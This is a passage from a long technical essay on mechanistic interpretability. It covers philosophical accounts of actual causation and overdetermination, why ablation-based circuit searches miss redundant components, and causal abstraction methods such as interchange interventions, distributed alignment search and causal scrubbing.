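A successful denoising experiment supports a claim of nearly this form, where A is the restored head and R is the rest of the corrupted run. Neither is enough alone, because the corrupted run does not produce the output without the restored head, and the head's activity needs later layers to process it.

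In the small network, A is sufficient for Y without any further conditions R, because Y = A or B. Mackie calls such a factor "at least an INUS condition". But on his analysis, to say that a factor caused an effect is usually also to claim that every other sufficient condition was absent on that occasion. A and B were both present, so the claim fails for each of them. Mackie accepted this result. If two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart together, each is redundant, because only one of them needed to hit. Mackie thought that the ordinary concept of a cause does not settle such cases, and that people are free to adopt a rule that counts each bullet as a cause.

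**The original Halpern-Pearl definition.** The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that runs the but-for test under a contingency, meaning a chosen setting of some other variables. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares it with two later versions. In all of them, the cause and the effect must actually have occurred, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous. The original version adds two conditions on the contingency, which may give the other variables values they did not actually have:

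- (a) Under the contingency, changing the proposed cause removes the effect.
- (b) Under the contingency, with the proposed cause at its actual value, the effect remains, even if any of the variables outside the contingency return to their actual values.

Under the contingency B = 0, Y is 0 when A is 0 and 1 when A is 1, so A is a cause. B is a cause by the same reasoning. The pair is not a further cause, because it contains a smaller cause. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) reaches the same conclusion about two arsonists whose matches would each have burned down the forest.

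Circuit researchers already use similar tests. Wang and colleagues removed possible substitutes before testing whether each head in their circuit mattered. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of the parameters that let a model predict the next token from the current one alone, counts a parameter as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour under some ablation of the rest. These tests correspond to condition (a) without condition (b). Halpern points out that (a) alone would make Billy's throw a cause even when Suzy's rock arrives first. For the same reason, such tests will count a backup head as a cause even if it was idle in the clean run.

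Even with both conditions, the original definition classifies too many things as causes. Suppose one person loads a gun that nobody fires, while another person shoots a prisoner with a different gun. Under this definition, loading the first gun is a cause of the prisoner's death, because the death would have depended on it if the first gun had been fired and the second had not. A 2005 update fixed this case, but others remained. Large networks must contain many components that would matter under some unusual setting of the others, so a permissive definition could make nearly all of them causes.

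Halpern's 2015 remedy, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, allows only contingencies that freeze variables at their actual values. Setting A to 0 while freezing B at 1 leaves Y at 1, so A is not a cause. Setting both A and B to 0 turns Y off, but setting either alone to 0 does not, so the pair is the cause. Halpern calls A and B each "part of a cause". *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies a measure of responsibility to a forest fire of the same form, and on that measure each part has a responsibility of one half. If Y required both A and B, each would be a cause with a responsibility of 1.

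| Account | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause | Y depends on the pair |
| Mackie | Redundant | Redundant | Only "A or B" was necessary |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | Cause | Cause | Not minimal, so not a cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

These verdicts can change when the model includes more detail. The new model might have a component Q between B and the output, with Q = (B and not A) and Y = A or Q. Y is the same as before for every setting of A and B, but Q is 0 when X = 1. Freezing Q at 0 and setting A to 0 turns Y off, so under the modified definition A is a cause by itself and B is not part of any cause. This is preemption, and Q corresponds to Billy's rock hitting the bottle. No experiment that changes only A and B can distinguish it from overdetermination, so a researcher has to look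 for something that behaves like Q and hold it fixed. Halpern, who gives a version of this case, accepts that the verdict depends on the variables in the model, because the choice of variables reflects what the modeller cares about. Researchers have less freedom in choosing variables for a neural network, because they can check whether a component like Q exists.

### Each component, or only the pair?

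Schaffer defends individualism, the view that each overdetermining factor is a cause. The opposing view, collectivism, is that only the factors together are a cause.

Schaffer argues partly from what we use causes for. Someone who knows that one rock is on its way can predict that the window will break, and mentioning that rock explains why the window broke. A vandal who threw it could not escape blame by pointing to a second vandal. Schaffer also argues that a complete process runs from each thrower's hand to the window. Most theories of causation now appeal to such processes to explain why Suzy's throw is a cause in the preemption case, where the effect does not depend on her throw either. Schaffer sees no reason to drop this appeal when both processes are complete. Finally, if neither rock caused anything, it is a mystery how the two together could break the window. If each caused part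 of the breaking, then each contributed enough to break the window by itself.

Most of this carries over to A and B. A's activity reaches the output, and knowing that A = 1 is enough to predict that Y = 1. But Schaffer also argues that each rock gives some control over the effect, since throwing it harder would have made the window shatter more violently. A gives no such control in the two-component network, because no setting of A changes Y while B = 1. Adjusting A would therefore not help someone steer the model on this input, whether or not A is a cause.

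Collectivists can reply that causes should make a difference. The philosopher Hugh Mellor argued that causes raise the probability of their effects, and one rock cannot raise the probability of a shattering that the other has already made certain. Schaffer answers that some clear causes lower the probability of their effects. For example, a vandal with a weak arm might throw first and so stop a stronger vandal from throwing. Halpern sees a different advantage in counting only the pair, which is that the modified definition distinguishes cases where Y needs both A and B from cases where it needs only one. The original definition makes A and B separate causes in both. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that the modified definition gets the cases backwards, since it gives two separate causes for an AND gate and one joint cause for an OR gate. The paper's own theory makes the pair the cause for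 an AND gate and either component the cause for an OR gate, with nothing to determine which.

*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) raises another difficulty for the modified definition. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, Bob would have lived without her dose, so Julie alone is the cause. But if Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Bob would have lived only if both had given less, so Jane becomes part of the cause even though she did the same thing in both versions. In a network, the alternatives are the values an experimenter substitutes, so whether one head belongs to a joint cause could depend on whether the experimenter sets another head to zero or to its average.

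Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, think the problem is asking what would happen without the cause. Tests that freeze variables also give the wrong answer for switches. Suppose an engineer diverts a train from the left track to the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If we freeze the fact that no train ran on the left track, the arrival depends on the switch, so both the updated and modified definitions count flipping it as a cause of the train's arrival. A component that merely chooses which of two equally good pathways carries a signal would likewise count as a cause of the signal's arrival. Andreas and Günther instead remove enough information from the model to leave the effect undecided, then ask whether adding the proposed cause settles it. In the two-component network, adding A = 1 settles that Y = 1. On their analysis, A, B and the pair are all causes of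 Y = 1, but flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival.

None of these accounts gives a reason to name A and leave out B, so researchers can disagree about which label fits A and still agree that a full description of the mechanism has to include both.

### Which experiments reveal both pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates, examines in its appendix whether experiments can recover the structure of this same network. The four candidate circuits contain neither component, A alone, B alone, or both. To run a candidate, the experimenter sets every component outside it to 0. A candidate therefore predicts that intervening on a component it leaves out has no effect.

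| Experiment | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without interventions, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the network perfectly, and only the empty circuit fails. A common way to choose between equally faithful circuits is to prefer the smaller one. That rules out {A, B}, the true structure, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

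Intervening on one component at a time solves the problem. If X is 1 with probability p, then {A} gives the wrong answer with probability 1 − p when the researcher sets B to 1, and {B} fails in the same way when the researcher sets A to 1. Only {A, B} gets every row right. The last two rows show that ablations are also informative if the researcher compares the result with each circuit's prediction. A researcher who checks only whether the output dropped will see no change in either row and discard both components.

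Adding interventions can only narrow the set of circuits that fit perfectly. But in this example we know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and finding interventions that expose them remains an open problem.

### What circuit searches leave out

Mueller describes the practical result as lower recall, meaning that a search finds a smaller share of the real causes. Suppose two neurons each raise a third neuron's activity almost to its maximum. When both are active, each adds little to the other's effect, so ablating either one alone barely changes the third neuron's activity. We have reason to expect such redundancy, because people can often delete many of a model's parameters, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss of performance. Mueller also argues that if networks store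 some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation studies will systematically miss those kinds.

One objection is that effects in networks are continuous, so even a redundant component should have a small effect. Mueller replies that researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which turns the continuous measure back into a binary one. In a similar debate in philosophy, Martin Bunzl claimed that true overdetermination is impossible, because each rock that hits a window makes some difference to exactly how the glass shatters. Schaffer answered that by this standard a distant dog's bark helps to cause a murder, because the sound slightly alters how the murder happens. Lowering the threshold enough to include every redundant head would likewise include most of the network.

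The other problem Mueller raises is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder. The boulder created the danger as well as prompting the escape, so the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

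Halpern has shown that causation is transitive along a chain from A through B to C if A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to C passes through B. Mueller thinks that neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, because many components influence each one and many paths bypass it. The whole residual stream after a layer could serve as a bottleneck that every path passes through, but it is too coarse to explain much. So arrows from A to B and from B to C in a circuit diagram do not guarantee that changing A would change C.

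This matters when a search keeps only components that affect the final output. Samuel Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. They used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activity into features. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but it had no incoming connections in their circuit, so the circuit did not explain how the model computed that feature.

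Mueller reran their method, changing only the outcome, from the difference between two logits to the activity of the layer 3 feature. The new circuit contained features missing from the old one. Layer 0 features responded to particular numbers, layer 1 features to series of numbers in any order, and layer 2 features to increasing series. Along a parallel path, earlier features responded to commas and later ones to commas in lists of numbers. These findings strengthened the case that the layer 3 feature handles succession, and indicated that it mainly handles numbers. The new circuit also included features that respond to numbered citations, which may reflect the particular texts in the sample. Including every local influence would make a circuit too large to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping only some of them.

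Mueller proposes several ways to avoid missing causes. Researchers should use more varied inputs, because components that look interchangeable on narrow data may behave differently elsewhere. For example, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms might have the same effect on a set of questions about countries. Researchers should also activate inactive components, not only ablate active ones, and keep a component if either change has an effect. This extends Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use both noising and denoising. Setting A to 1 when X = 0 is an intervention of this kind, and it reveals A as a cause at once. Mueller also proposes building toy models with known redundant causes to check which search methods find them.

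Counting redundant components as causes does not require giving up counterfactuals. Mueller considers theories in which a cause transfers a conserved quantity to its effect, but it is unclear what that quantity would be in a transformer. Counterfactual experiments on networks, by contrast, are easy to run.

### Evidence from language models since 2024

Mueller conceded that the effects of several components often add up, as in an additive gate, and that researchers can then find each component by ablating it alone. Mueller also conceded that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024, although researchers had documented preemption and widespread redundancy.

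Chen and colleagues have since come closest to a demonstration. They found that removing one incoming connection from an OR gate in GPT-2 small had little effect. Backup components are an unlikely explanation, because removing a connection changes only the receiving component's input and leaves the other senders' outputs unchanged. Components further downstream could still compensate, so the evidence is strong but not conclusive.

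*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that redundancy can grow as a language model trains. Removing one head from an identified circuit cut the capability to a median of 5 per cent of its original level, while removing a random head outside the circuit left it at 99 to 102 per cent. Late in training, however, circuits spread into redundant copies, and removing a single head no longer had a clear effect. The smallest group of heads whose joint removal destroyed the ability to copy text grew from one or two in small models early in training to three in large models late in training. These results show that single ablations can fail to reveal a circuit's role, but joint removal does not distinguish simultaneous causes from backups that switch on after the first removal.

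Whether a component looks redundant also depends on the unit of analysis. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines a language model whose feed-forward units carry out readable logical operations. One unit distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words, yet ablating its output barely changed next-token predictions (by less than 0.001 nats). The paper explains that training spreads each feature over many units, and recommends removing the feature's direction in activation space, which removes the feature from all those units at once. A unit that looks redundant on its own may therefore be part of a direction that is not redundant.

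Researchers sometimes describe effects as redundancy when they are not overdetermination. In overdetermination, as in an OR gate with both inputs on, removing either input alone has no effect, so removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the separate removals. An AND gate produces a joint effect smaller than the sum, because removing one input already does all the damage. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found this second pattern in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Ablating two features from the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 0.59 times the sum. The paper takes this shortfall as a sign that each feature carries a redundant copy, but overdetermination would have made the joint effect larger than the sum.

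### The cost of testing sets of components

The direct way to find redundant causes is to ablate components in combination. A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible sets of components, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads or all 487,344 triples is manageable, but the number of combinations rises quickly for larger sets or for finer components such as neurons.

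Combining ablation with injection takes far fewer experiments, only two per component, but it does not always work. Suppose that three components copy the input, and the output appears when at least two of them are active. Ablating one leaves two active, so the output still appears. Injecting one component's activation into an inactive network does not produce the output. Both experiments miss all three components, and only a test on pairs reveals them.

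Searches for minimal circuits face a related problem. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four grades of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the components are active. Component v₁ copies x₂. Components v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, so they cancel. Components v₄ and v₅ are each active when exactly one input is 1, so they cancel too. The sixth component is never active, so the network computes x₂.

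| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit is faithful | {v₁} |

The locally minimal circuit shows why removing components one at a time is misleading. Removing v₂ alone leaves nothing to cancel v₃, so the circuit fails. Removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which computes x₂ correctly. In an OR gate, single removals make working components look idle, but here they make v₂ and v₃ look essential even though the circuit works without them.

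Adolfi and colleagues, who introduced quasi-minimality, showed that a search can find such a circuit with a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. The full network is faithful and the empty one is not, so if components are removed in a fixed order, some removal must make the circuit unfaithful. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a removal in about eight tests for 144 heads. Guaranteeing local minimality takes a number of tests that grows with the square of the size, on the order of 20,000 for the same heads, and even a locally minimal circuit can be one like {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Each test can also take a lot of computation if it has to prove that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of inputs.

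In the two-component network, {A} and {B} each satisfy all four grades of minimality. The circuit {A, B} fails even the weakest grade, because removing either component leaves it faithful. A search for a minimal circuit will therefore return only one pathway, which depends on the order in which the search removes components. A faster search would not fix this problem.

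## The view that a mechanism is an algorithm matched under intervention (causal abstraction)

Even a search that found every redundant pathway would return only a list of parts, and two networks can have the same list while computing different things. According to the theory of causal abstraction, a claim about a mechanism should also include what the parts compute. Such a claim has the form "this network carries out this algorithm", and it is true if interventions on the algorithm and on the network have matching effects.

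In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) offer the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They argue that we already know a network's equations but lack a description that is both understandable to people and faithful to the network. The three-step rule that solves IOI prompts is such a description.

### Two models and a map

The theory compares two causal models. The low-level model L is the network, with a variable for each piece of activity that a researcher could set. The high-level model H is the proposed algorithm, which has only a few variables. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm a set of network variables and a function that converts their activity into a value of that variable. The sets must not overlap, and some parts of the network may belong to none of them.

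Together, these functions form a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. They also determine a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For example, if a researcher sets some neurons to activity that τ translates as S = 5, then ω translates the intervention as do(S = 5). The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every such intervention i,

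τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

where "Run" gives the values of all the variables once the model has finished. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. The two routes "commute" if they always lead to the same values.

Without interventions, the condition requires only that the algorithm's values can be decoded from the network's activity, which a good probe could also show. Interventions test whether the network uses those values.

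### One interchange intervention

Suppose that a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and a researcher suspects that it adds a and b first. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, S:

S = a + b
output = S + c

The researcher also suspects that a particular component holds S. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a base and a source. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 6, 9), S is 10 and the output is 19.

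1. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base input but sets S to 10, its value on the source input. The output is 10 + 3 = 13.
2. The researcher runs the network on the source input and saves the component's activity.
3. The researcher runs the network on the base input, overwrites the component's activity with the saved activity, and lets everything after it recompute.
4. The researcher compares the two outputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network also gives 13.

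Neither input produces 13 by itself. To reach it, the network has to combine a and b from one input with c from the other. Other hypotheses about the component predict different outputs:

| What the component passes on | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| a | 9 |
| b | 10 |
| c | 12 |
| a + b | 13 |
| a + c | 15 |
| b + c | 16 |
| a + b + c | 19 |

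This test measures something different from restoration. If we treat the base input as the corrupted prompt and the source as the clean one, a component that holds a + b has a restored fraction of (13 − 6) / (19 − 6), or 0.54. A late component that holds the finished total has a restored fraction of 1 but fails the test for S. The final residual stream fails in the same way, even though it trivially restores every behaviour.

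The saved activity comes from a real run, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the network encodes S. In a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, Erik explains that interchange interventions therefore produce matching interventions on the two models without anyone writing down τ. But without τ the researcher cannot easily compare intermediate values, so in practice the test compares only outputs.

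Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree after 940 of 1,000 random interventions, the IIA is 94 per cent. Even an IIA of 100 per cent would not prove that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, because intermediate variables could disagree without affecting the output.

The score also depends on which swaps the researcher samples. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such scores as averages over a stated set of inputs and interventions. Swapping each variable of the algorithm with probability 0.5 disturbs the computation much more than swapping with probability 0.1, so the two scores support different claims. By one of Asiaee's formulas, a researcher needs about 4,600 interventions to estimate a score to within 2 percentage points with 95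 per cent confidence. The formula assumes that the researcher chose that number beforehand and did not stop when the score looked good.

### Patching, necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching is the part of an interchange intervention performed on the network. In denoising, the corrupted prompt is the base input and the clean prompt is the source. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count patching, ablation and several other methods as special cases of causal abstraction. They treat causal mediation, in which an input affects the output through a component, as abstraction by a three-variable chain from input to component to output. Path patching inserts activity from a run that already contained an interchange intervention.

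On this view, calling a single component "the mechanism" means claiming that the algorithm is a chain from the input through that component to the output. If the chain is exactly right, the input affects the output only through the component, so patching in its clean activity should restore the clean output completely. A restored fraction of 0.80 means the chain is only approximately right. Even a fraction of 1 supports only a minimal algorithm that leaves open what the component computes.

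Under causal abstraction, the algorithm predicts whether a component is necessary or sufficient, and the component does not have to be either to be part of the explanation. For the two-component network, the algorithm "Y = A or B" predicts that the output survives the loss of A, so that result supports an explanation that includes A. The same algorithm fits the preemption version of the network, so a researcher who cares whether B was a cause or a backup has to add the component Q to the algorithm.

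The claim that a circuit is sufficient on its own needs an additional test, because the commuting condition concerns interventions on the parts of the network that the alignment uses and leaves the rest running as usual. To show that the rest doesn't matter, a researcher has to disturb it and check that the output stays the same.

### Learned alignments

Networks often spread one variable over many neurons, and the same neurons may help to store several variables. Suppose that the adding network stores S and c in two neurons,

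h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c
h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c

and computes its output as −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + c. The neurons' values are (−0.6, 4.2) on the base input and (−1.2, 13.4) on the source input. Swapping only the first neuron gives an output of 6.12, and swapping only the second gives 18.88. Neither matches the prediction of 13, so a researcher who tested single neurons would reject a correct hypothesis.

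But 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals S exactly. If the researcher swaps the activity along this direction and leaves the activity along the perpendicular direction unchanged, the neurons' values become (3.6, 9.8) and the output is 13.

Atticus Geiger and co-authors introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such directions by training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which in outline is as follows.

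1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. An orthogonal matrix, which in effect rotates the space of activity, re-expresses the layer's activity in new coordinates. A fixed group of coordinates represents each variable.
3. For many pairs of inputs, the program copies a variable's coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish.
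4. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay the same.
5. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that the training did not use.

An early success concerned hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that no alignment with sets of neurons revealed this algorithm in a trained network, but that a rotation of the network's activation space did.

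Training the alignment is also risky, because the search optimises the same kind of score that researchers then cite as evidence. A learned direction can even score well through a pathway the network does not normally use.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a related test called causal scrubbing. It makes only swaps that should not change the output if the hypothesis is right. In the addition example, the base input (1, 2, 3) has S = 3. Scrubbing replaces the activity of the component that holds S with its activity on another input with the same S, such as (3, 0, 7). It takes c from a different input in which c is also 3. Parts of the network that are unimportant according to the hypothesis receive activity from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the output should still be 6.

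To make these swaps independent, the method first unfolds the network into a tree, with a separate copy of each component for every path that runs through it. The copies can then receive different inputs, so scrubbing can combine inputs in ways that interchange interventions on the original network cannot. Scrubbing then compares averages over all the base inputs, usually of the model's loss, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

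Scrubbing and interchange interventions can disagree. Suppose the network computes 2S + c, while the hypothesis is still that it computes S + c. Scrubbing keeps S and c the same, so the output doesn't change and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention exposes the mistake, because after the swap described earlier the network gives 23 and the algorithm gives 13. Scrubbing misses it because it tests which differences between inputs matter to the network, without comparing the network's output to the algorithm's.

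Both methods can also accept a hypothesis that full causal abstraction rejects. Erik's example is a network whose output is constant. Any algorithm with the same constant output passes both tests, however elaborate its intermediate steps, because nothing that happens earlier can affect the output. Full causal abstraction also requires the intermediate values to match, so it rejects invented steps. The same problem arises whenever part of a proposed algorithm has no effect on the output. Preferring simpler algorithms might exclude many of these cases, though Erik is unsure whether it would exclude them all.

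### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a modest kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be modest. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, given interventions that use only values from actual runs. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
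- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activity that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak for a language model. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore numerical rounding.

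The proof relies on the map being unrestricted. Every input produces different activity in a layer, so the activity identifies the input. The map can therefore look up the value that a variable of the algorithm should have for that input and place it in a separate coordinate. An interchange may then create a combination of coordinates that no actual input produces. The map can turn this combination back into any activity, including activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activity exists. There are always enough suitable settings of the activity, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many possible interventions.

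A network that adds b and c first would therefore also count as adding a and b first, because the map would add a and b itself and then push the network towards 13. Under such a permissive standard, the claim "this network adds a and b first" could be true whatever order the network adds in.

The experiments show that training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues first trained small networks, with three layers of 16 neurons, to over 99 per cent accuracy on a numerical version of hierarchical equality. Linear maps fitted the algorithm that checks both pairs much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps the two intermediate results. Non-linear maps fitted nearly perfectly in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. Non-linear maps even reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, where guessing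 would give about 50 per cent.

They then tested four sizes of Pythia language model, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, on IOI. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the person who gives something is named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted models of every size. The fit was perfect when the weights were random, and somewhat worse for the two smaller models after training.

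The 410-million-parameter model begins to master the task at about step 3,000 of its training. The most complex map achieved nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and approached 100 per cent only at the end. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. When the network could not yet solve it, the most complex map seems to have learned the task itself.

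The dilemma in the paper's title is about which maps to allow. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that networks encode information linearly, and may miss variables encoded in another way, while those who allow any map can confirm any algorithm. Between these extremes, a more complex map generally fits better, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers who used probes had the same problem, because a sufficiently powerful probe can learn a task instead of revealing what the network encodes.

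### Reasons to limit the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard note that the theorem resembles an older argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. They argued that on a naive theory of computation, almost any physical system implements almost any program, because we can choose how to match its states with the program's. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. The new theorem is stronger because it assumes a requirement of this kind and still yields a trivial result.

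They accept the theorem but deny that it is much of a problem. They argue that, on a purely interventionist account, even a contrived map offers real control, because someone who had it could change one variable of the algorithm at a time and get the predicted output. They therefore accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, after further training, or across a task with no exact boundaries.

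Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child does so by checking each pair and comparing the results, and can also tell up from down, the child should succeed when arrows replace the faces. An alignment gives us reason to expect this if it uses the system's own way of storing information, but not if it works like a lookup table of past inputs.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. They repeated the IOI test on the 410-million-parameter model, using one set of names to train the map and another to test it. When the model's weights were random, they could no longer find a map that worked. In the fully trained model, the non-linear map still achieved perfect IIA and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not distinguished the trained model from the random one.

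The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and training may fail to find it. Sutter and colleagues tested a third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object and computes the answer in one further step. IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit over 99 per cent of 1,000 training examples, but no more than 55 per cent of 1.28 million. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasise this difficulty, but the difficulty offers limited reassurance because the same kind of map easily fitted the other two algorithms.

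One independent reason to prefer linear maps is that later components of a network begin by multiplying activity by a matrix of weights, so they can easily use a variable that is encoded linearly. This makes linear maps a sensible place to start, but it doesn't exclude other encodings, because those components then apply non-linear functions. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks store sequences in a clearly non-linear form. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model.

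Jing Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables in language models, and the results helped to predict how the models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes achieved an IIA above the network's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps too can learn part of the task.

Limiting the complexity of the map may not be enough either. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small circuit that checks the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. No component checks the second pair. But the final answer agrees with the first check exactly when the second pair matches, so a short formula can recover the result of the missing check from those two values. Under that map, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. To imitate a change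 to the first check alone, though, an experimenter would have to replace the rule that computes the final answer. Many people would deny that this circuit really uses the two-check algorithm, even though the map is simple.

A map's performance on new kinds of input is therefore a better reason to trust it than its linearity. This test applies to maps of any form and doesn't presuppose how networks store information. But researchers must choose what counts as new, and the evidence so far from new names covers one task and one model size. More than one algorithm may also pass the test, because several can fit even a very small network. The claim that a network carries out an algorithm is definite only if the researcher also states what kind of map the claim relies on and which inputs it covers.

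### Tests with known answers

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures such as IIA can detect a wrong explanation when the map is fixed in advance. They tested over thirty measures on ten systems whose correct high-level explanations are known. The systems include a simulated gas, explained by the law that describes it; a classic computer chip, explained by its instruction set; and a transformer that a compiler built from a known program. For each system, they also prepared deliberately broken explanations.

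Measures based on causal abstraction were the most reliable at telling valid explanations from broken ones. Measures that compare only ordinary outputs, or the information that a system's states contain, did worse. The team then planted six subtler errors in small models. IIA detected two of them, while a new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. The new measure samples interventions, applies them to both models, translates the low-level result and averages the disagreement. It also adds noise to the parts that the explanation leaves out. Without this noise, it missed two of the errors, one of which involved a hidden common cause.

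About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the broken explanations. The number needed to find an error grows in proportion to the error's rarity. In one test, the wrong explanation of a sorting program failed only when the first item in the list was the smallest. With a list of 15 items, that happens once in 15 times on average, so a short test could easily miss the error.

These results support the use of interventions, but they do not resolve the dilemma. The team built every map by hand, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot by itself exclude a map made complex enough to pass. The explanation left out parts in only two of the ten systems, so the check on such parts did not apply to the other eight.

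Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without proposing what that algorithm is. They regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient to show that a network runs it. Their method creates variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, so the variants should still use the original network's algorithm. If two networks share an algorithm, the activity of one network's variants should resemble the other network's activity about as closely as it resembles that of the network they were made from. The method's score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when these comparisons do not distinguish the two networks.

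To check the method, they devised six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On IOI, the score was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

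Each comparison behind the score measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into another's, so the method shares an assumption with linear alignment maps. That assumption was good enough to tell the algorithms apart in the test with known answers. But the networks in that test were all derived from transformers that Sun and Toneva had coded by hand to run a chosen algorithm, and a network that learned its task from data may store its variables less neatly.

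## The view that a mechanism is an organised set of parts, not only a set of causes

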